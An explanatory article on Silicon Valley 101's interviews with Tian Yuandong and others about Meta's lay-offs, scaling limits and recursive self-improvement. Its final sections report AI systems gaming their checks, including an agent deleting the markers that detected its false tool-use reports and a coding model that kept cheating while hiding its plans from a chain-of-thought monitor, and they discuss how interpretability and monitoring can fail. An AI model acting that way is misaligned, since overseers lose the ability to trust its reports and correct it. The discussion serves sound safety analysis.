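# Chen Qian's Silicon Valley 101 interviews with AI researchers, founders and investors

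## Who is Chen Qian, and which Silicon Valley 101 interviews are hers?

Chen Qian (陈茜) is a journalist and co-founder of Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101, or Valley101), a Chinese-language outlet in Silicon Valley that runs an audio podcast and a video channel. She interviews AI researchers, founders and investors, many of them Chinese-born, for viewers in China and abroad. Some of this work also reaches readers who don't know the outlet. In November 2025 Tian Yuandong (田渊栋), a former research director at Meta, talked to the video channel about the company's lay-offs and his doubts about how the industry builds its models. Two days later The Star reported his remarks in English in *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025).

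A few technical terms come up often in these conversations. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. These models underlie today's chatbots and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user. A model learns through training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", to improve its predictions.

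A model is open or closed depending on whether its developer publishes those numbers. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. The training data and code often stay private, so "open-weight" means that less is shared than "open source" does. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the maker's app or a paid connection for programmers.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, so two guests who give different dates for AGI may only disagree about what the term means.

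### From CNBC to Silicon Valley 101

Chen worked in financial television before covering AI. According to *Qian Chen*, her entry on the professional profile site The Org, she earned a bachelor's degree at Syracuse University and a master's in data journalism at Stanford, and also studied in Hong Kong and New York. She reported for Phoenix TV, a Chinese-language broadcaster, and for Wall Street Multimedia. At CNBC Asia she worked in two languages and presented a financial segment. The Org lists the segment's audience as more than 100 million, which is probably the reach of the stations carrying it. She also moderated sessions of East Tech West, CNBC's technology conference, in Davos and Asia.

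The Org lists her as working at CNBC from 2019, with no end date, and as co-founder and chief operating officer of Silicon Valley 101. *Qian Chen*, her speaker biography for CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, lists the CNBC job as a former one. CES put her on its start-up stage, in a session about investing in AI.

The podcast is the easier half of the outlet to document. Its first episode came out on 10 February 2020, and Silicon Valley 101's *Episode Archive* listed 247 episodes by May 2026, with about one added each week recently. The podcast covered AI early. On 24 July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, it released an episode on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, and told listeners that the technology would have a deep influence for five to ten years or longer, a prediction that has held up well. In December 2023, a month after OpenAI's board dismissed and then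 reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, the podcast spent an hour on how the company governs itself.

The podcast is still a general programme, though Silicon Valley 101 bills it as a technology podcast. Of the sixteen numbered episodes in the outlet's archive from mid-August to mid-December 2025, seven were mainly about AI or robots. The others covered subjects such as hair loss, trading cards, sportswear, the bidding for Warner Bros. and how Procter & Gamble produces chief executives.

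Silicon Valley 101's video channel is separate from its podcast, and the two don't carry the same programmes. The Org mentions explainers and documentaries as well as podcasts, so much of what the channel shows has no interviewer in the way that Chen is one. Tian's interview ran on the video channel on 12 November 2025 but isn't in the podcast feed, where that month's episodes were about trading cards, hair loss, data centre financing and investment in robotics.

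A CES biography that was online by February 2025 credits the two shows with "over 3 million subscribers across the globe". The figure combines podcast and video subscribers without a breakdown by platform, so someone who follows both could be counted twice. It is best read as the outlet's own claim about its size.

### From video to text, and into English

Silicon Valley 101 first publishes an interview as a video in Chinese, then as an article on its account on WeChat, a messaging app where Chinese publishers also post articles. Huxiu, 36Kr and TMTPost, three Chinese business and technology news sites, and the web portal NetEase carry copies. Much of what circulates in English is a machine translation of one of these copies. Chen Qian's name appears as "Chen Xi" in some of these translations because the character 茜 can be read as either *qiàn* or *xī*.

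Chen interviewed Tian for the second time in June 2026. By then he had co-founded Recursive Superintelligence ("Recursive"), a company that aims to have AI improve AI. On the morning of 6 June, the outlet posted a text version to its NetEase (网易) account as *46.5亿估值的RSI新旅途、AI自进化、职场“蒸馏”与当代生存法则* (2026), a title covering the company's valuation, self-improving AI and rules for surviving at work. According to a note near the top, the article is a rewriting of the video, which was the second in a series on "neolabs", new and heavily funded AI research companies founded by people from the large laboratories.

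Huxiu (虎嗅网) ran the interview the following afternoon under a gentler headline, *在AI时代，我们该如何找到自己的意义？* (2026), roughly "In the age of AI, how do we find our own meaning?" Its editors credited the outlet's WeChat account and also printed the WeChat title, which begins with a line about fish that must evolve because the water has gone. The interview therefore appeared under three titles in two days. Huxiu also put a four-part summary above it, in words that are neither Chen's nor Tian's.

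The headlines are harmless, but the opening paragraphs disagree about what Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had called for. According to the NetEase text, on 5 June it urged leading laboratories to prepare a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down when AI starts to speed up its own improvement. According to the Huxiu text, it called for a worldwide pause in AI development. 36Kr also has the "pause" wording, which suggests that both sites copied it from the same text, most likely the WeChat article, and that the outlet itself published two accounts of the same event. The NetEase version is safer to rely on because it gives a date and spells out what Anthropic was asking for.

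The conversation itself differs much less between the two copies. The exchanges about why Tian joined Recursive, who his co-founders are and why investors funded a company with no product match word for word, though NetEase sets some sentences in bold.

However, the copies can agree and still be wrong. Both have Tian telling Chen that Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, founded an earlier company, MetaMind, "at Meta" before Salesforce bought it. MetaMind was an independent start-up, and Salesforce bought it in 2016, five years before Facebook took the name Meta. Tian may have misspoken, or somebody preparing the text may have confused the two names. Only the video could show which happened, because the reprints all come from the same edited article and repeat its errors.

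The Chinese text is a tidied version of Tian's speech, which mixed Chinese and English (he says "co-founder" and "head of research" in English). An English quotation from him is therefore a translation of that tidied text. It conveys his general meaning well enough, but an argument that depends on his exact wording needs more care.

### Whose interview is it?

Both transcripts put the name 陈茜 before each question, which is strong evidence that she conducted the interviews. The credits name only the outlet. Huxiu's byline for the June conversation is 硅谷101, as is the source line at NetEase. News reports are less useful than the transcripts. The Star, which carried a South China Morning Post story on the November interview, credits only "the Chinese video channel Silicon Valley 101".

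The podcast's site has a page for each host. Silicon Valley 101's *刘一鸣* lists four episodes between November 2025 and March 2026 for Liu Yiming, a co-host and contributing researcher. Three cover investing in robotics, the AI assistant Clawdbot and the effect of agents on the business-software industry, and the fourth is a history of Chinese electric-car batteries. Liu is only an occasional presenter, since the feed has well over two hundred episodes, but these programmes show that an AI interview from Silicon Valley 101 is not necessarily Chen's.

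The archive's episode lists don't show which interviews are Chen Qian's. Each entry has a title, date, running time, subject tags and usually a one-sentence description, but no host. The tags are also inconsistent. In autumn 2025, a search for "ai" returned only eleven episodes and would have missed a July programme on agents and the turning point to AGI, which the outlet had tagged "agi" and "ai agent".

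The most likely mistake is to count Tian's episode of 28 March 2024 as the first of three conversations between him and Chen Qian. The archive's entry for that episode lists no host, and nothing else in it shows that she was the interviewer. Tian still worked at Meta at the time, and the episode was about AGI and the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models.

The November 2025 interview can be credited to Chen, though the evidence is indirect. When Tian returned in June, Chen began by saying that they had last talked half a year earlier, when he had just left Meta, and that he had told her many teams and companies were in touch with him. Tian replied that the flood of messages came in late October and early November. These details fit the programme that The Star dates to Wednesday 12 November, and Chen speaks of it as her own conversation. This is slightly weaker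 evidence than her name beside the questions would be, but it is hard to explain in any other way.

The table sets these two interviews beside other AI programmes from the outlet that a reader might take for hers.

| Date | Programme | Guest or subject | Interviewer or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2023 | Podcast, E134 | OpenAI's governance | No host in the archive |
| 28 March 2024 | Podcast, E145 | Tian Yuandong, then at Meta | No host in the archive |
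| 25 July 2025 | Podcast, E201 | Agents and AGI | No host in the archive |
| 9 September 2025 | Podcast, E206 | Open models for robots | No host in the archive |
| 12 November 2025 | Video | Tian Yuandong, after leaving Meta | **Chen Qian**, by her own later account |
| 27 November 2025 | Podcast, E216 | Investing in robotics | Liu Yiming |
| 3 February 2026 | Podcast, E224 | The AI assistant Clawdbot | Liu Yiming |
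| 13 February 2026 | Podcast, E225 | Agents and business software | Liu Yiming |
| 6 June 2026 (text) | Video, neolab series | Tian Yuandong, at Recursive | **Chen Qian**, named in the transcript |

The two interviews most firmly credited to Chen are both with Tian, so in the second she could return to what he had said in the first. In November, he told her he wanted his next job to combine engineering with frontier research. When she reminded him of this in June, he said he had already known roughly where he was going at the time but had not been free to tell her.

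## What did Tian Yuandong say about Meta, scaling and the limits of language models?

Tian's March 2024 podcast episode ran for 54 minutes. Silicon Valley 101's summary said that all his research answers the question of how neural networks, the layers of adjustable numbers inside language models, work. The outlet also tagged the episode with synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, and Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Chen is tagged in a November 2023 episode on the turmoil at OpenAI but not in this one, which slightly suggests that someone else interviewed Tian.

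Tian had just lost his job when Chen interviewed him in November 2025. PodDeck, a podcast summary site, gives the video's title as, roughly, "After Meta's lay-offs, some regrets and thoughts about AI". Tian looked back on ten years at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, and said the most valuable thing he gained there was research taste, a sense of which problems are worth working on.

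### The contest for computing power at Meta

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs across FAIR and its AI product and infrastructure teams. Tian told Chen that limited computing power had already caused conflicts inside the group as large language models became the whole industry's main concern. Training a language model can occupy thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips, which researchers then cannot use for their experiments. Meta had to ration its chips even with a promised AI investment of $72 billion for 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

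Wallstreetcn's *Meta layoffs follow-up* (2025), published nearly three weeks before the interview, supports his account of the conflict. It described severe competition for resources among Meta's AI teams. Industry insiders in the article also called the department bloated, and some people linked the cuts to the poor performance of Meta's language models Llama 3 and Llama 4.

It is less clear whether the conflict caused the lay-offs. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labelling company Scale AI before becoming Meta's AI chief, gave staff a different reason. In a memo quoted by Fortune, he wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Both explanations could be true, since a department can have too many people and too few chips at once. Tian came close to Wang's view in June 2026, when he told Chen that the teams building large models were becoming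 smaller and faster, with less friction, and that he had seen the problems of big teams first-hand.

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, treated the interview mainly as an insider's account of the restructuring. In a long passage copied by the social-media account AkhenOsiris, the paper wrote that Tian's assessment "appeared to substantiate" why Meta had let people go. The Star ran a copy of the story under a stronger headline, which attributed to an "ex-researcher" the claim that competition for resources triggered the lay-offs. In the story itself, Tian says only that scarce computing power triggered internal conflicts, and the newspaper made the link to the lay-offs.

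### Why more computing power buys less and less

The Post also reported Tian's doubts about scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model, train it on more text and use more computing power. Researchers call the measure of error the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. Developers can therefore train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text.

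The curve flattens, however. Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every word in a text. The avoidable part follows a power law:

E(C) = E₀ × C^(−b)

C is the computing power as a multiple of the starting amount, E₀ is the avoidable error at the start, and b sets how fast the error falls. Researchers at OpenAI measured a b of about 0.05 for language models in 2020. If b is 0.046, a tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the avoidable error. The table applies that rule to an imaginary model whose first training run costs $1 million.

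| Cost of the training run | Avoidable error | Improvement on the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.00 | – |
| $10 million | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| $100 million | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| $1 billion | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| $10 billion | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The first improvement costs an extra $9 million, while the last is smaller and costs an extra $9 billion. Halving the error would take almost four million times the original computing power.

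This arithmetic explains the most widely repeated line from the interview. In its introduction to Tian's second conversation with Chen, reprinted by Huxiu, Silicon Valley 101 recalled that he had called large language models "a pessimistic future". If scale is the only way to improve them, each step takes about ten times the resources of the one before, and the chips, electricity or text will eventually run out. Tian wanted researchers to look for kinds of models that improve more efficiently. "Compute isn't everything," he said in the Post's English version. "We need a deeper understanding of how models work."

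Chen had presented a similar view in an earlier programme. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, she and several AI specialists discussed why the launch had disappointed people. According to PodDeck's summary, the programme's conclusion was that scaling had hit a wall and the next advance would have to come from something else, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or designs other than the transformer.

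A good objection to the gloomy reading of the curve is that loss measures prediction, and a small fall in loss can go with a large gain in what a model can do. On one benchmark, OpenAI's reasoning models went from about 26% to 88% as the computing power used for reinforcement learning grew ten-thousandfold. That much computing is expensive, but the final model is far more useful than the first, and a company may reasonably decide that it is worth the money.

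### How much a person needs to read

Tian's second argument was that developers now train language models on far more tokens (words or pieces of words) than any human could take in. He called the models "an interesting path" but questioned whether they were "the right one".

A twenty-year-old can reason, hold a conversation and learn a trade after taking in far fewer words than a large language model is trained on. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words, or roughly 300 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 50,000 times as many.

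From this Tian concluded only that "perhaps our current training algorithms are not optimal." That inference is sound, because people show that a learner can become generally capable on little text, so a method that needs 50,000 times as much is probably wasteful somewhere. But it doesn't follow that the method will fail, just as aeroplanes can cross oceans despite burning far more energy than birds.

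The comparison also slightly overstates how efficiently people learn, because it counts only words and leaves out everything a child sees and touches, as well as whatever evolution built into the brain. A language model also ends up with dozens of languages and some knowledge of nearly every academic subject, which no twenty-year-old has. A fairer test would count the examples each learner needs to pick up one new skill. People still seem to need far fewer, though how many fewer depends on the skill.

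Tian added that language models lacked the human ability to obtain data and dig deeper into it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from text that other people have collected. A scientist with one odd measurement can ask what would explain it and design another experiment to get the missing data. If human efficiency comes from this ability, more text won't give models the same efficiency. This part of Tian's argument depends least on the price of chips.

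Some material attributed to this interview comes from other sources. An article on 36Kr by Hundun, a Chinese business-education company, quotes Chen's programme only at the start, and the rest draws on a separate talk by Tian.

By June 2026 Tian had helped found Recursive, but he had not changed his mind about scale. Huxiu's editors wrote in their summary above the second interview that piling up computing power is unsustainable and that companies will compete instead on new model designs. But Tian told Chen that self-improving AI would also take a great deal of computing power, and he hoped that understanding a model's inner workings would let researchers judge it before an expensive training run had finished.

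### What happened to the loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its successive models had predicted unseen samples of the company's own computer code after pretraining. METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

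This counts against Tian's pessimistic forecast. A year after he gave it, the basic ability of language models was improving faster than before, and the gains came from the same stage of training where he and Chen's GPT-5 panel had seen diminishing returns. Anyone who took "a pessimistic future" to mean that progress was about to stall was wrong, at least for 2026.

His diagnosis holds up much better. If scaling alone predicts that the loss will fall more slowly, and it falls faster instead, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI found better ways to train. Someone who thinks the existing algorithms are "not optimal" would expect that to be possible. The curve can't separate a better algorithm from better data, and it covers one company's models on one kind of text. Still, it fits "compute isn't everything" better than the belief that only size matters. Tian seems to have been right that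 there was a lot of room for better methods, but too pessimistic about how soon people would find them and whether they would work on language models.

The record doesn't measure the gap in data. Loss shows how well a model predicts, and a model could predict much better while still needing thousands of times more text than a person does.

### Can AI find new theorems?

Tian also thought AI lacked the insight to find new mathematical theorems. The mathematician Terence Tao had similar doubts for a time. In an interview that PodDeck summarises, Tao said that AI had solved about fifty of the problems left by Paul Erdős and then reached a plateau. He compared AI to robots jumping about in the dark, which can clear low walls but can't climb cliffs. He thought ideas had become almost effortless to produce, and that the hard part was now checking them.

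That picture became outdated in the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle around. The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Tao had described checking as the bottleneck. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

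A defender of Tian could reply that people had posed these questions, and that proving a famous conjecture takes less insight than thinking of it. The reply has some force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted another of the October proofs, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

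*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, is harder to explain away. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time this takes must grow essentially with the square of the list's length, and they had built many other results on that assumption. An internal Anthropic model proved the assumption false, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof. The saving is tiny, since the exponent falls only from 2 to 1.9992, but the model overturned a standard working assumption rather than completing a proof of something the field already believed.

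So the claim about theorems, taken in its ordinary sense, has turned out to be wrong. The proofs don't settle the narrower doubt about whether AI can decide which questions are worth answering, an ability close to the research taste Tian valued from his years at FAIR. They also don't show that the models learned mathematics from anywhere near as little material as a student needs, so they don't change his point about data.

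### Jobs, and the fish in the shrinking pool

In November 2025 Tian also discussed the market for AI talent and said he wanted to become a "super-researcher". According to PodDeck, he had an offer for another job before Meta dismissed him.

In June 2026 he made a broader and much darker forecast. According to Huxiu's summary, he argued that AI could already do most of the work of Level 4 and Level 5 engineers at large technology companies, grades that range from people a few years into their careers to senior engineers. He said that the wave of lay-offs had arrived and that the big companies would need fewer and fewer people, a trend he expected to speed up over the next three to five years.

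He compared employees of these companies to fish in a drying puddle. Those who keep moving between big companies are like fish jumping from pool to pool, each with less water than the last. In the outlet's introduction, the fish instead leaps out of a tank and has to become a "four-dimensional creature" to survive. Both versions lead to the same advice, that people should stop being screws in someone else's machine and find a direction of their own that they want to explore.

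Chen's programme also covered the complaint that companies "distil" their staff, drawing out what employees know until the company no longer needs them. The term comes from machine learning, where it means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In the conversation, the practice was compared to a technique in Chinese martial-arts fiction that drains an opponent's strength.

The forecast extends to between 2029 and 2031, so it is too early to judge. Meta's October 2025 cuts are poor evidence for it, even though Tian lost his job in them. Wang said the cuts were meant to speed up decisions, and Tian complained about computing power. Neither is a case of AI taking over an engineer's work.

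The advice is also easier for some people to follow than for others. If large companies need fewer engineers overall, one engineer can still find a place by becoming unusual, but that doesn't create places for the rest. Tian had unusually good options when he left Meta. Several start-ups wanted him as head of AI or head of research, and he held out for a role as co-founder. He told Chen that he also writes novels, and that Recursive attracted him partly as a chance to experience a different life.

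## What did she ask about self-improving AI and its safety?

Recursive had no product when Tian returned to Chen's programme in June 2026. It had worked in secret for about four months before launching publicly in May, with $650 million from investors at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Chen asked Tian why investors had paid so much and what the company was trying to build. She then asked him four questions about whether people could check and control an AI that improves itself.

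### Eight founders and no product

Tian said Recursive had eight co-founders because their skills complemented one another. Richard Socher, the chief executive, had been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and then founded the search company You.com. Xiong Caiming had helped run Salesforce's research. Tim Rocktäschel and Jeff Clune work on open-endedness, which means building systems that keep producing new and useful ideas without a fixed goal. Josh Tobin had led work on agents at OpenAI, Alexey Dosovitskiy had helped invent a widely used design for image recognition, and Tim Shi had been chief technology officer of the AI company Cresta. Tian works with Xiong on model design, post-training (the stages after pretraining that shape how a model behaves) and the software that runs agents. According to Huxiu, the company had about 25 people and wanted 40.

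Tian told Chen that the company raised so much because the best investors bet on people. A plan that sounds right today may be out of date in two months, he said, so investors look at what the founders have done before and how quickly they can react together. GV, Google's venture capital arm, co-led the round and gave a more technical reason. Its *Recursive Superintelligence* argues that pretraining needs help from "orthogonal S-curves", separate lines of progress that start slowly, speed up and then level off. Neither reason is evidence that the method works. At about $186 million per employee, the price makes sense only as a bet on a small chance of an enormous return.

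Tian thought the big companies were copying one another and that small ones could work on what the big ones had no time for. The point about small companies doesn't fit Recursive's own subject well, because OpenAI is working on it too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and it wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

He also commented on three rival neolabs, in remarks that Huxiu's editors summarised. He guessed that Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was looking for a new way to train models. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs was combining robots with world models, which predict how their surroundings will change. He was most sceptical of Ineffable Intelligence, where David Silver hopes to use reinforcement learning alone, without language models. Tian thought pretraining sets the limit on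 what reinforcement learning can achieve.

Reinforcement learning can only reward something the learner has already tried, so a learner that starts from nothing may never find a good answer. Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?") summarises a podcast discussion in which Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave an estimate consistent with this. He said that training on synthetic reasoning data takes a model about 80% of the way before reinforcement learning begins. Silver has a strong counterexample in AlphaZero, a project he led, which learned chess and Go from their rules alone. But games can be scored perfectly and replayed with almost no effort, and most research has neither advantage.

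### From chores to hypotheses

Tian told Chen that recursive self-improvement means using AI to improve some part of AI, then starting again from the stronger version. AI would first take over the tedious and repetitive parts of research, which people can't do around the clock. After that, it would look for new ideas and test them itself. The company eventually aims to build a system that turns computing power into new knowledge.

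Chen got a more concrete example in August 2026 from Cao Yuan (曹原), a former Google DeepMind scientist who co-founded the start-up Unreasonable Labs. In Huxiu's *对话前DeepMind曹原* (2026), the text version of the interview, he describes an agent that reads a model's training code and identifies a setting that may be too low. The agent proposes a higher value, edits the code, runs it in an isolated test environment and checks the results. If the model has improved, the agent goes further in the same direction. Otherwise, it tries something else.

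One successful round of this makes a better model, but a November 2026 article on Huxiu calls the process recursive only if the result makes the system better at carrying out the next round. An agent that fixes more bugs has improved, but it begins to improve recursively when it rewrites its own tools and can then rewrite itself faster.

The article also traces the idea to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than people could design an even cleverer one. Jürgen Schmidhuber later described a "Gödel machine", a program that may change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change will help. Hardly any real change can be proved helpful in this way, so today's researchers run the change and test it instead. This makes the work possible, but any weakness in the test weakens the whole process.

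Cao doubted that AI could come up with original hypotheses. Chen asked him whether it could invent a new mathematical object, as people once did with the eigenvalues of a matrix, and he said it couldn't at present. When she asked whether it never would, he replied that forming abstract concepts may not be a computable process. According to Huxiu's *深度对话：AI for Science 爆发了，但真正的天花板还没到* (2026), another writer's notes on the conversation, he gave the example of a language model shown three geese, four birds and five trees, which he said would never arrive at the idea of number without mathematical training.

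That goes much too far. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reports units that responded to particular quantities in a network trained only to recognise objects. A sense of quantity is less than the concept of number, but it is a step towards it that Cao's example rules out. People also form concepts with a physical brain, and he gave no reason why a computer couldn't do what the brain does. His more modest claim, that present systems mostly recombine what they have learned, is harder to dismiss.

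### How far has it got?

Tian put the technology at level 1 or 2 out of 10, according to Huxiu's summary. He added that each step is useful in itself, even if the project doesn't fully succeed.

Later in the year, Qu Ao, a researcher from MIT who had worked at ByteDance, gave a similar assessment in Ifeng's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), saying that only partial loops work today. The November article on Huxiu reached the same conclusion, because people still choose the goals, the tests and the budget. In its most striking example, one agent at the start-up Weco spent eight days rewriting another's code and beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years. Weco still claimed only the lowest of three levels of self-improvement.

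AI already writes most of the code at some laboratories. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026. Google DeepMind has given two different answers on whether this speeds up research. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

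Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how both things can be true. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that writing code takes 30% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then goes only about 1.4 times faster. Even instant code would barely improve on that, because the other 70%, which includes choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish, would take as long as before. Tian's step from chores to hypotheses therefore matters far more than a rising percentage of machine-written code.

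By 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Things may have changed in a few weeks, or AI may help the company release models sooner without changing the long-run trend. The October statement deserves more weight for now because it came with measurements. Google also has a reason to sound optimistic, since a headline in The Information has a DeepMind executive describing the enormous sums being spent on data centres as a bet on recursive self-improvement (*Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*).

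### Better, or better at the test?

Chen asked Tian whether a self-improving system gains real ability or only learns to fit its test. He said he hoped for real ability. In his view, AI can now do roughly what an undergraduate can, and Recursive wants it to reach the level of a doctoral student and then a researcher. He sees benchmarks as a means to that end and cares most about whether AI can finish valuable work.

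This is a sensible goal, but it doesn't tell an engineer how to notice when a system is cheating. Clune, one of Tian's co-founders, has seen a system cheat. He helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop it from falsely reporting that it had used tools. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports that one version got a perfect score by deleting the markers they used to detect the false reports.

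The November article on Huxiu lists other failures. Weco's system produced speed-ups that turned out to be false. In R-Zero, a model sets itself problems and treats its own most common answer as correct, so the answer key gets worse as the problems get harder. The article recommends hiding some of the tests and keeping the scoring private, which works better than telling the system not to cheat. An agent can't tune itself to questions it never sees, although a hidden test can still become less reliable if developers use it for repeated rounds of selection.

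### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Chen then asked whether people could remain reliable judges once AI designs its own experiments and assesses the results. If another AI does the judging, somebody has to evaluate that one too. Tian answered that AI can't yet judge to a human standard, so people can keep judging for now. He expected many standards to become subjective later. For example, two good programmers may disagree about how to organise a program without either being wrong. He thought evaluation would move away from benchmarks and towards whether people find the final product useful and satisfying.

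He was right about the present. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of ideas for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. Small differences mean little with so few pairs, but the newer models are much better than their predecessors at doing research and not visibly better at judging it.

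People judged the pairs better than the models did, but they still disagreed with the experts on nearly one in four, which is too often to rely on a single reviewer.

AI does far better on problems where results can be scored. Huxiu's *RSI* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which usually leaves the strong model short of its full ability. Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in a combined 800 hours, while human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents could try an idea, read the score and try again. Proposals for new lines of safety research have no such score, so a laboratory could soon produce ideas much faster than it can judge them.

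Human checking is expensive as well. Cao told Chen that if AI could do 80% of economically valuable work but a person had to verify every piece, it would be better not to use AI. This is an exaggeration, because checking work often costs less than doing it, but it explains why companies will want machines to do the checking before they are ready.

Tian's long-term answer is less convincing, because a model with a hidden flaw can satisfy everyone until the flaw matters. Satisfaction is a reasonable test of a program's layout, where a bad choice only wastes some time. In the discussion that Zhang summarised, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, offered a better account of the human role. He thought that even if AI did all the technical work, people would still have to decide what they wanted from it.

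### Can people read a model that rewrites itself?

Chen next asked Tian about interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. She reminded him of his view that the field needs it to keep a superintelligence from doing harm if scaling succeeds, and to understand the failed model if it doesn't. She then asked whether interpretability would become harder once an AI could change its own code or weights.

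Tian replied that it would become more important, which is a different point from whether it would become harder. It probably would. Researchers build their tools by studying a particular model, often by matching patterns in its internal numbers to ideas such as a city or a lie. New weights can change those patterns, and a new design may have no equivalent of them. If the system changes every day, researchers have to repeat the work every day or rely on what they learned about the previous day's model.

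He said it matters for two reasons. People who understand a model's mechanism can roughly foresee what threat it might pose. They can also save computing power by catching failures early, since developers often learn only at the end of a training run whether the model is any good. Stopping a failed 90-day run on 10,000 chips at day 30 would save 600,000 chip-days.

Evidence from small models suggests that such early warnings are possible. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny network learning to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. For a long time the network seemed only to memorise its examples, and then its score on new ones suddenly jumped. Measurements of its internal workings had been rising steadily before the jump. Nobody has shown that this works as neatly for the abilities that matter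 in a large model.

The difficulty comes from using the same measurements for both purposes. If 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a dangerous flaw and an internal test catches 95 of them, a developer who discards those 95 makes the collection safer. But the test missed the five flawed models that remain, so running it again won't reveal them. If the developer builds the next generation from the remaining models, and the flaw happens to raise their scores, the developer will be selecting for models that have the flaw and pass the test.

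Something close to this has happened with chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an experiment in which one model read a coding model's reasoning and caught it planning to cheat on its tests. When the researchers also penalised such plans during training, the coding model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intentions.

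Interpretability can serve both safety and speed, but a laboratory needs separate tools for each. It could use one set of measurements to choose models and reserve another for audits, keeping it out of training altogether. Commercial pressure makes this harder, because it is tempting to use a reserved measurement that could save a month of computing.

Tian and Chen also compared chain of thought with latent reasoning, in which a model thinks in its internal numbers and never turns the intermediate steps into words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues including Tian, describes a version he helped develop at Meta. Normally a model picks a word, adds it to the text and reads the result. This version instead fed its internal state straight back in as the next input, which let it keep several possible next steps open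 at once. It did better than written reasoning on some puzzles that need planning, but it leaves an overseer no sentences to read. A chain of thought can be misleading, but without one, safety would depend even more on interpretability, and a company that wants faster reasoning has good reason to stop using it.

### Discovery or loss of control?

Recursive wants its AI to run for long periods and produce ideas that people wouldn't expect. Chen asked where "beyond human expectations" ends and "out of control" begins, and how the company would keep the system under control. Tian again pointed to interpretability. If people can see what the model found and inspect how it works, they can judge whether it is out of control or has only made an unexpected discovery. A clip of the interview on Sina Finance, *RSI实验室田渊栋解析AI递归自我改进，安全与可解释性成焦点* (2026), made the same point.

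That relies heavily on a young science. Inspection can reveal a problem, but someone must inspect the system before it acts and be able to stop it. A strange result is also easier to judge than a strange plan. People can take their time checking a surprising proof line by line, but an agent with access to a company's computers may do damage while they are still trying to understand its plan.

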